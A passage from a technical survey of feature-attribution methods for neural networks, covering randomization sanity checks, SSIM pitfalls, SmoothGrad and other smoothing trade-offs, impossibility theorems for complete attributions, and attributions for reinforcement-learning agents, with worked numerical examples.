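At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG and Shapley values both give (3, 1) for class a and (3, −1) for class b. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and x₁ has the larger attribution in both. They become identical when we take absolute values, as Saliency usually does. When two class probabilities add up to one, their signed attributions differ only in sign, so absolute Saliency gives the same map for both classes however well trained the model is.

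The similarity of 0.8 is correct, since x₁ raises both scores equally. But x₁ does not affect which class wins, because f_a − f_b = 2x₂. Someone who wants to know why the model preferred a to b should explain this difference directly, which gives (0, 2). For IG and Shapley values, subtracting the two signed attributions gives the same result.

Guided Backpropagation and a related method, DeconvNet, produce clearer pictures than Saliency but are less sensitive to the class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) conclude in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that both methods essentially recover part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision.

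*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces the failure of many modified backpropagation rules to convergence, in which signals sent back from different outputs end up pointing in nearly the same direction. This can happen when a rule passes back only positive contributions. For example, let the signals for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let each layer replace (a, b) with (2a + b, a + b). After two layers they are (5, 3) and (3, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.999, so the map at the input barely depends on which class the user chose. Signals need not converge when weights can be negative. For instance, a layer that replaces (a, b) with (a − b, a + b) keeps the two signals at right angles at any depth. Sixt and colleagues say that convergence is a problem only when the backpropagation algorithm is modified, so it does not affect Saliency or IG, which use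 unmodified gradients.

### Moving or removing the evidence

An attribution could change with the model's weights and the target class and still highlight the wrong part of the input. To check for this, testers need to know where the evidence is, and with natural data they rarely do. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) avoid this problem by building tasks in which they decide what the evidence is.

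One test uses pictures of digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy, and the same image is then explained with each. Another test puts two photographs side by side in random order, say an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always comes from the same group of five classes, so the network should rely on the espresso wherever it appears. An explainer that returned the input would also highlight the espresso in either position, but the second object makes this failure detectable because the explainer would highlight the baboon too.

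Saliency and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in these tasks, and the maps for random networks looked different. This contradicts the earlier verdict on Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld attribute the contradiction to the task, which confounds the original test. A digit on a black background is the only object in its image. If a trained network relies on the digit and a random network happens to respond to it too, the two maps should look alike, and their similarity is not evidence against the explainer.

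They express this with a causal graph in which the task influences both the trained model and the images that the tester explains. To isolate the effect of the model, one averages over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map, M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. In the simplest case, one task is ordinary digit recognition and the other is detecting whether the bottom half of a digit is missing, as it is in half of that task's images. A complete digit is therefore twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference is about zero on the ordinary task but clearly nonzero on the half-digit task, so the average is nonzero.

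The argument shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to the model. It is less reassuring for someone whose task resembles ordinary digit recognition, where the average hides a difference of about zero. The evidence also consists of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that if both explainers pass a fair version of the test, it may be too weak to choose between them. This fits a result in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), where every explainer passed full randomization on a synthetic dataset.

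Removing the evidence is easier, because the tester can use the attribution to locate it and then measure the change in the output. Binder, Weber and colleagues did this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022). They replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each photograph, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation scored clearly better than Saliency, gradient × input and IG. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the input. Yet both Guided Backpropagation and LRP had scored worse than those gradient methods when Binder and colleagues randomized the weights.

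Neither ranking is obviously right. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring produces partly implausible images and that altering them another way would give different results. An edge detector would be a useful control, since blurring sharp details probably worsens a classifier's performance whichever attribution method highlights them.

### Noise also passes

Binder and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. It compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

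SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μs are the average scores in the patch, the σ²s are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. In the weight test, a low SSIM between the maps before and after randomization is a good result for the explainer.

If two patches have the same average, a variance of 0.04 each and a correlation of 0.5, their SSIM is 0.51 when C₂ is 0.0009. If they are unrelated noise with the same average and variance, their covariance is zero and SSIM is 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove more generally that, with the averages fixed and no negative covariance, expected SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. Random scores therefore get an almost perfect result, even though they contain no information about either network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which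 may be why Saliency does so well.

SSIM can also overstate how similar two maps are. If a patch is blank in both maps, both fractions equal 1, and the patch gets the maximum score. With a black baseline, IG leaves the black background of a digit blank for every network. If 80% of the patches are blank and the rest are unrelated, the average SSIM is about 0.8. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this case by using SSIM only on ImageNet photographs.

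The table compares three artificial explainers, all of them useless.

| What the explainer returns | New run | New training seed | Slightly different input | Random weights | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Same | Same | Slight change | Same | Same |
| Fresh random scores | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Random scores, with a seed computed from the weights, input and class | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

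Random noise can pass tests of discrimination, just as a constant attribution can pass tests of stability. Rerunning the method on the unchanged model exposes noise that is redrawn on each run. GradientSHAP needs this control because, with five draws, some of the change after randomization is only sampling error. A rerun can't expose the seeded noise in the last row or the noise-like part of a real gradient, because both are deterministic. Moving the input slightly can expose them, though an accurate gradient may also jump where the model's function bends.

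The other part of Binder and colleagues' explanation is that randomizing only the top layers preserves some of the trained network's behavior. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is now the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomized top layers. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever g is, so a correct attribution gives that pixel zero both before and after randomization.

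Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose every activation in one group is at least five times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights with mean zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's contribution exceeds it at most 6% of the time. This limit rises to 25% if there are 25 times as many small activations as large ones, so a large, faint background can still contribute more.

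Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed. An accurate attribution map should change little in this case, but the test penalizes methods whose maps change little.

They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomization has any effect on an explainer, but should not be used to rank the explainers that pass. They suggest that randomizing from the input up might be more informative, because this removes the strongly activated features. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original version, randomizing an image model from the output down and reporting the absolute rank correlation, which was 0.98 for unrelated gradients in the example above.

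*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two revisions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT) that try to deal with noise. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces SSIM and other similarity measures with a measure of how much more complex the attribution becomes when all the weights are randomized at once. Complexity should not increase if the attribution is pure noise, which is already as disordered as it can be, or if the explainer just returns the input. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) develops both tests further.

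In the 2023 paper's experiments, both revisions made the test more reliable, but each has a drawback. Averaging to remove noise means testing a smoothed version of the explainer, which may behave differently from the one people use. Efficient MPRT assumes that a random network should have a more complex explanation than a trained one, and Binder and colleagues' results on preserved activations give some reason to doubt that this holds for every architecture.

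### Random networks as a statistical control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, since many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against networks that lack the proposed mechanism.

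The tester first chooses a number T that measures how well the explanation fits the network. For attributions, the paper suggests the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing each feature. The tester then applies the same explainer to B randomized networks, computes T for each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so a result below the usual 0.05 requires at least 20.

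The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted a film review's sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. Sentiment was already easy to read from the words themselves, so beating guessing didn't show that the information came from BERT's training.

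Random networks are a better control for attributions than the random masks that Adebayo and colleagues compared with real maps in *Sanity Checks*. The same image and architecture shape a random network's map, so comparing it with the real map can show how much similarity the input alone produces. Random masks can't show this because they contain no trace of the input.

However, the suggested T doesn't measure discriminative power, because it compares each attribution with the network it came from. In a linear model, IG exactly equals the effect of resetting each feature to the baseline, so T is 1 for the trained network and for all B random networks. The p-value is then 1, and a perfect explainer looks no better than chance.

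One remedy is to compare every attribution with the feature effects in the trained network. The trained network's attribution should match those effects better than attributions from random networks do. IG on a linear model passes this test easily. The explainer that returns the input gives the same attribution for every network, so every comparison is a tie and p is correctly 1.

The choice of random network also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, including randomizing one block of layers, shuffling the labels and using a checkpoint from partway through training. Beating a fully random network shows only that training affected the attribution. A partly trained checkpoint is a harder comparison because it may already use many of the same features as the finished model.

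## What smoothing steadies and what it erases

A noisy attribution changes whenever the input, the model or the explained class changes, but most of that change is noise. Averaging removes noise and can make the real differences easier to see, but averaging over too wide a region removes those differences too.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look grainy, with high scores on scattered pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They followed one pixel's gradient along a short line from a photograph to a very slightly noisier copy. Every image on the line looked the same to a person, and the network classified each one correctly, but the gradient changed considerably.

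Their remedy is to add random noise to n copies of the input and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + zₖ)

Each zₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every feature. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient of another function, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)], which is the model's output averaged over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore describes the local slope of f_σ correctly, but f_σ may behave differently from the original model f.

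Differences arise partly because the noise can push pixels outside their valid range. About half of the noisy copies of a black pixel fall below the minimum valid value, and the network never saw such values in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps to these samples, and puts the proportion as high as 12.6%.

### A bend and a ripple

The one-feature model max(0, x) has a gradient of 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Blurring turns this step into Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attributions at −0.1 and +0.1 are 0 and 1 without blurring and move closer together as σ grows.

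Adding a small ripple, 0.02·sin(100x), changes the output by at most 0.02, but the ripple's gradient swings between −2 and 2, a larger change than the step from 0 to 1. The ripple has the same slope at −0.1 and +0.1, so the gradients at those two points still differ by 1. But if we pick one point at random from a full cycle of the ripple around each, the point on the right has the lower gradient 31% of the time.

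Blurring multiplies the ripple's gradient by exp(−5000σ²). At σ = 0.05, this removes the ripple almost completely and keeps 95% of the gap.

| σ | Gap between −0.1 and +0.1 | Ripple left in the gradient | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | under 0.00001 | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | none | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | none | 30% |
| 1 | 0.08 | none | 39% |

The middle columns assume unlimited noisy copies. For the smoothed rows, the last column assumes 50 copies with fresh noise at −0.1 and at +0.1. With unlimited copies, even a gap of 0.08 would always give the right order. With 50, the ripple leaves a sampling error of about 0.2 in each score, which rarely changes the order when the gap is 0.95 but often does when it is 0.08. As σ increases, smoothing therefore helps discrimination at first and then harms it, and at σ = 1 the order is wrong more often than with no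 smoothing.

The ripple is part of the model, so removing it isn't always right. The right σ depends on the size of the input change the user has in mind. Moving from x = 0.1 to 0.3 raises the output by 0.19. The raw gradient at 0.1 is −0.68, which predicts a fall of 0.14, while the blurred gradient at σ = 0.05 predicts a rise of 0.20. For a move of only 0.001, the raw gradient is more accurate. The output falls by 0.0006, and the raw gradient predicts a fall of 0.0007, while the blurred gradient predicts a rise of 0.001.

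The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. The ripple's positive and negative slopes cancel when we average the signed gradients. Taking absolute values first, as a program built around Saliency might, prevents this, and the gap at σ = 0.05 falls from 0.95 to 0.16.

### Averaging along paths and over baselines

IG and GradientSHAP also average gradients, but not over a neighbourhood of the input. With a single feature, completeness means IG equals f(x) − f(x′), so the ripple contributes at most 0.02 for any input, apart from a constant set by the baseline. IG also has no σ to choose. The bend makes the attributions at −0.1 and +0.1 differ by only 0.1, because that is how much it changes the output.

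With several features, IG averages only along its own line, and a ripple that runs across the line survives. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.02·sin(100(x₂ − x₁))

The output is always within 0.02 of x₁, so x₂ hardly affects it. But x₂ − x₁ is zero all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the ripple's slope stays at its maximum and nothing cancels. IG therefore gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. Changing x₂ from 1 to 1.03 tilts the line across the ripple, and the scores become 0.91 and 0.10.

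| Explainer | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.03) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (0.91, 0.10) |
| GradientSHAP, long-run average | (0.82, 0.18) | (1.17, −0.17) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

GradientSHAP's baselines here are scattered around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature. Its lines start in different places and cross the ripple at different angles, so averaging over them removes most of the ripple. Some remains because the lines all end at the input, and near it they are too close together for averaging to remove much. SmoothGrad averages in every direction and removes the ripple entirely.

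Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, likewise describe path averaging as an incomplete cure for noise.

### Curvature

An attribution based on gradients changes quickly where the model's slope changes quickly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a model with one unit, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is the activation function and w is the list of weights. For each unit of distance that the input moves, the gradient can change by at most

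max|H″| · ‖w‖²

and IG by at most

max|H′| · ‖w‖ + ½ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖

Here H′ is the slope of the activation function and H″ is its curvature. A ReLU has infinite curvature at its bend, so both bounds are infinite. Blurring the ReLU with Gaussian noise lowers the maximum curvature to 0.4/σ, so doubling σ halves the bound on the gradient. The bound on IG falls by less, because its first term depends only on slope and remains even if the model is linear.

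### What a Lipschitz constant rules out

If an attribution φ has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two inputs x and z

‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − x‖

So the attributions of two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L·d. For the blurred ReLU, L is 0.4/σ. At σ = 1, the gradients at −0.1 and +0.1 can differ by at most 0.08, which is their actual difference to two decimal places. At σ = 0.05, the limit is 1.6, which rules out nothing because the gradient always lies between 0 and 1.

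For SmoothGrad in general, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives the constant as G/2σ, where G is the length of the model's largest gradient. This is too low when gradients can change sign. For example, the function |x| has G = 1, so the claimed maximum is 0.5/σ, but its blurred gradient rises at a rate of 0.8/σ at zero. A constant of 0.8G/σ is correct for every model.

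With that constant, the limit rarely matters for images. Two gradients of length G or less can't differ by more than 2G, so the limit adds something only for inputs closer together than 2.5σ. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, that distance is 0.5. Changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range moves an image this far, as does changing every value in a standard 224 × 224 colour image by about 0.0013. Photographs that look different are usually much further apart, so the limit doesn't restrict the difference between their SmoothGrad attributions to less than 2G.

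The limit also applies only to one model and one explained output. The earlier class scores 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ have constant gradients, (3, 1) and (3, −1), so L is zero even though the gradients distinguish the classes. An explainer that returns the input as its attribution has L = 1 but gives both classes the same attribution. A low L therefore neither prevents attributions from distinguishing classes or models nor ensures that they will. The same is true of guarantees about direction, such as the minimum cosine similarity between attributions of nearby inputs in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024).

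Blurring can still erase a difference between models. At x = 0.1, the models max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.2) have gradients of 1 and 0. Blurring reduces this gap to 0.95 at σ = 0.05 and 0.08 at σ = 1. These values are the same as before because moving the bend has the same effect as moving the input. But if the models are x and 2x, their gradients differ by 1 at every σ.

Averaging is linear, so the difference between the SmoothGrad attributions of models f and g is the smoothed gradient of f − g. Smoothing preserves differences in behavior that extend over distances much greater than the noise scale σ and removes those confined to distances much shorter than σ. The same applies to two classes of one network.

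### Evidence for a general trade-off

Ye and Farnia (2024) claim in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that smoothing increases stability but reduces fidelity. By stability they mean that the attribution changes little when the model is trained on different data. They prove an upper bound on how much replacing one training example can change the attribution, and this bound falls as σ grows. A second upper bound, on what they call fidelity error, grows in proportion to σ√m for an input with m features.

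Ye and Farnia define fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed attribution and the raw gradient. Smoothing can only help by moving the attribution away from the raw gradient, so this definition makes some conflict with stability unavoidable. In the ripple example, the distance at σ = 0.05 is as much as 2, nearly all of it ripple, and the smoothed attribution is the better guide to a change of 0.2. Ye and Farnia recommend staying close to the raw gradient for debugging and preferring stability for learning about the data. This advice doesn't depend on what the distance is called, and it resembles Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's.

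Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure both sides of the trade-off using spatial frequencies. A grainy heatmap has much of its power at high frequencies, and a soft one has little. They calculate the expected frequency, EF, by averaging the frequencies in the map weighted by their share of the power. They regard an explainer that smooths as explaining a substitute model f̃, and define the explanation gap as

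gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

taken over the data. The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap by the difference in expected frequency between the explainer's map and the raw gradient's map. The raw gradient therefore has a gap of zero by definition.

The table gives their results, multiplied by 10⁴, for a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns are for a network trained with a smooth version of the ReLU.

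| Explainer | EF, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | EF, smooth | Gap, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| IG | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and GradCAM produce much softer maps and have the largest gaps. Since the estimated gap is just the change in frequency, a method that softens the map must have a gap, whether it removes noise or evidence. The estimate also ignores position, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But if an attribution moved all its scores from an espresso cup to a baboon elsewhere in the picture, its frequencies could stay the same, and the estimated gap would then be zero.

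How soft a heatmap looks is also separate from how slowly the attribution changes with the input. A linear model with random weights, for example, has a grainy gradient map that is the same for every input. On ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that SmoothGrad barely changed the expected frequency, from 0.222 to 0.221. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad cut max-sensitivity on the same architecture from 1.290 to 0.597. The noise settings may have differed, but attributions can evidently become much steadier without looking much softer.

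*Playing the Network Backward* also provides the clearest counterexample to a general trade-off. It compares explainers on 565 test images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and uses 200 of them to measure max-sensitivity. Localization is the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's outline, and the pointing game is the share of images whose highest score falls inside it. Pixel flipping alters the highest-scored pixels first and tracks the network's output, so a lower result is better.

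| Explainer on ViT-B/16 | Localization | Pointing game | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |

In this comparison, SmoothGrad, with 50 copies and noise of 20% of the pixel range, beats the raw gradient on every measure, and LRP-γ, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, beats SmoothGrad on every measure. In the ripple example, a small amount of blur also improves both stability and discriminative power. The comparison is limited because an explainer could outline the object for any network, even an untrained one.

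The paper does find a trade-off within its own method, which passes credit backwards through the network. A temperature setting controls how evenly each unit divides that credit. The default version has a localization of 0.509 and a max-sensitivity of 0.166. A version tuned for localization reaches 0.711, but its max-sensitivity rises to 0.729. These figures don't isolate the effect of temperature, because the tuned version lowers it and also changes several other settings. The default version is the steadiest method in the main comparison, and its map also changed least when all the network's weights were randomized, with a rank correlation of 0.45. We would expect this if the method were stable partly because it is insensitive to the model, but a single case can't establish that.

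Myana and colleagues propose another method with a temperature, τ. At each step from the baseline to the input, the method divides the change in output among the features in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. For the network max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are about (2, 0) when τ = 0.1, (1.46, 0.54) when τ = 3, and (1, 1) when τ = 1,000.

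Myana and colleagues prove a bound, proportional to 1/τ, on the part of the instability caused by shifting weights. They also acknowledge that a high temperature τ spreads the scores evenly, so the scores no longer discriminate between features. Stability and discriminative power therefore trade off in this example, and the extreme case is a method that divides the output equally among all the features.

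With τ = 3, they report attributions that are on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method's, with almost the same fidelity. But as they point out, their fidelity tests use only the order of the scores. The order in the example is still correct at τ = 1,000, so such tests would miss nearly all of the flattening. The method also gives some credit to features the model ignores. If we add an unused third feature to the example, it gets 16% of the credit at τ = 3.

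SmoothGrad did worse than IG in these tests on all six networks in the main table, both when the highest-scored pixels were added to a blank image and when they were removed. That comparison can't show whether smoothing helped or hurt, because IG also differs from SmoothGrad in using a baseline and multiplying by the input.

### Training a smoother model

Instead of blurring the explanation, one can train a model that needs less blurring. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus, a function that follows nearly the same shape but curves gradually through the bend:

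SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

A lower β gives a gentler curve. With β = 0.9, the gap is zero, and the expected frequency of the raw gradient's map fell from 0.390 to 0.202, below the 0.286 that SmoothGrad reached on the ReLU network.

The zero means only that the raw gradient describes the new network. Retraining can change which features a network uses, so the new network's explanations may be wrong for the ReLU network that a hospital already uses. Networks with the smooth activation also took longer to converge, and Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network at a preset accuracy to keep the comparison fair.

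Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a smoothing block of their own near the start of the network. Adversarial training alters images to cause as many errors as possible and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The block blurs each feature map, the grid of activations that a filter produces, and adds the result to the original map. It blurs across positions in the image, whereas SmoothGrad averages over different values of the same pixels.

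They compared three versions of each network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Imagenette. Adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when random noise was added to the input. The blurring block made them steadier still, but relative output stability got worse.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
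|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, Imagenette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Pixel-removal score, Imagenette (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes attributions less stable relative to the output, and that blurring restores the stability. In their main results, however, blurring recovers only part of the loss, and the ordinary network remains the most stable by this measure. The loss may come from the measure itself, which divides by the change in the network's scores. Adversarial training makes those scores change less when the input changes, so the measure can get worse even if the attributions are no less steady.

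The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. On Imagenette, the maps that are most stable under input noise come from the blurred network, which makes nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. The pixel-removal score, however, gives no evidence that these maps describe their network less well than the ordinary network's maps describe the ordinary network.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring as well. Cleaner maps led the students to trust the adversarially trained networks more, even though these were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on both datasets.

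### One attribution, opposite behaviors

An attribution can fail to distinguish two models even without smoothing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) traces one such failure to completeness, a property that both IG and SHAP satisfy.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly from x = 1 will raise the output. The baseline is 0, and there are two possible models:

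- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B is f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and falls with a slope of −1 after that.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1. With a single feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the difference between these outputs, so IG and SHAP both give it a score of 1 in each model. Yet raising x above 1 increases model A's output and decreases model B's.

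The main theorem generalizes this example. It applies to any explainer that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP qualify, as does the long-run average of GradientSHAP. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
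- The possible models must include ones that behave in any way the user wants to test inside the neighbourhood, and that outside it consist of two linear pieces. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this for piecewise-linear behavior.

Under these conditions, for any behavior near the input and any score, some model has both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell one behavior from another. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the test's worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. They prove that

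specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with both at ½.

The gradient does distinguish the models in the example, whose slopes are 1 and −1, provided the user keeps the signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. The claim holds if the radius that counts as small enough can depend on the model, but they state it with one radius for every model in the class. That can't be right for a class of arbitrarily curved models, because for any fixed radius, some sharply curved model has zero slope at the input and its output still changes a lot within the radius.

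SmoothGrad is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At σ = 0.05 it gives almost exactly 1 for model A and −1 for model B. At σ = 1 it gives 1 for model A and 0.05 for model B, so the sign for model B is wrong. The wider smoothing averages in gradients from much of the rising part of model B, which IG also includes because its path starts at the baseline.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a large set of models, and real networks may be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average over a simple family that includes ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that at x = 1 the sign of a complete attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of the models. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31%. But with a fixed baseline of 0.8, which also meets their stated condition,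 the signs disagree for only 2%, so the claim needs a further assumption, such as an average baseline of zero. A baseline close to the input makes a complete attribution more local and more informative about small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. SHAP and IG predicted these results little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, all five methods were close to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simple enough for a local slope to remain accurate over a wider range.

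They recommend testing the model directly, by changing the feature and rerunning the model. For one named feature, this takes a few runs. For ten features that may interact, such as the pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity. This assumes that the features vary by up to 5% and that the output never changes faster than the input.

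## How stable attributions are for reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward instead of by labelled examples. The program, called the agent, observes a state s, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in a video game, and takes an action a, such as moving the paddle left. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onwards,

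G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for every action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. An actor-critic agent learns both a policy and a value estimate.

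An explainer can treat any of these networks as a function f whose input is the state, but the task differs from explaining a classifier in several ways. The user must choose whether to explain the action, its probability, its Q-value or the state value. The test states and background data usually come from the agent's own play, so they may differ between two agents in the same game. Explanations also form a sequence in time, and an agent may switch from one action to its opposite between two nearly identical frames.

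### Value and advantage

The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the difference between its Q-value and the state value, so

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V(s) is the same for every action, so only the advantage separates them. But V(s) can still dominate an attribution for Q.

In this invented example, an agent moves left or right with equal probability, so V is the mean of the two Q-values. The first feature, perhaps the time remaining, changes both Q-values equally. Increasing the second, perhaps the position of an obstacle, raises the Q-value for left and lowers the one for right by the same amount. The gradient of V is (10, 0), and the gradient of the advantage is (0, 1) for left and (0, −1) for right.

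| Gradient explained | Left | Right | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| Q-value, absolute scores | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | 1 |
| Advantage | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Advantage, absolute scores | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The advantage gradients explain why the agent preferred left, provided the user keeps their signs. The Q-value gradients are correct but don't explain that preference, as with the two class scores compared earlier.

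A large value gradient can also make a Q-value attribution look stable. Suppose a slight change to the state reverses the gradient of the advantage for the action "left", from (0, 1) to (0, −1). The advantage attribution changes by 200% of its length, but the Q-value attribution, which includes the value gradient, changes by only 20%.

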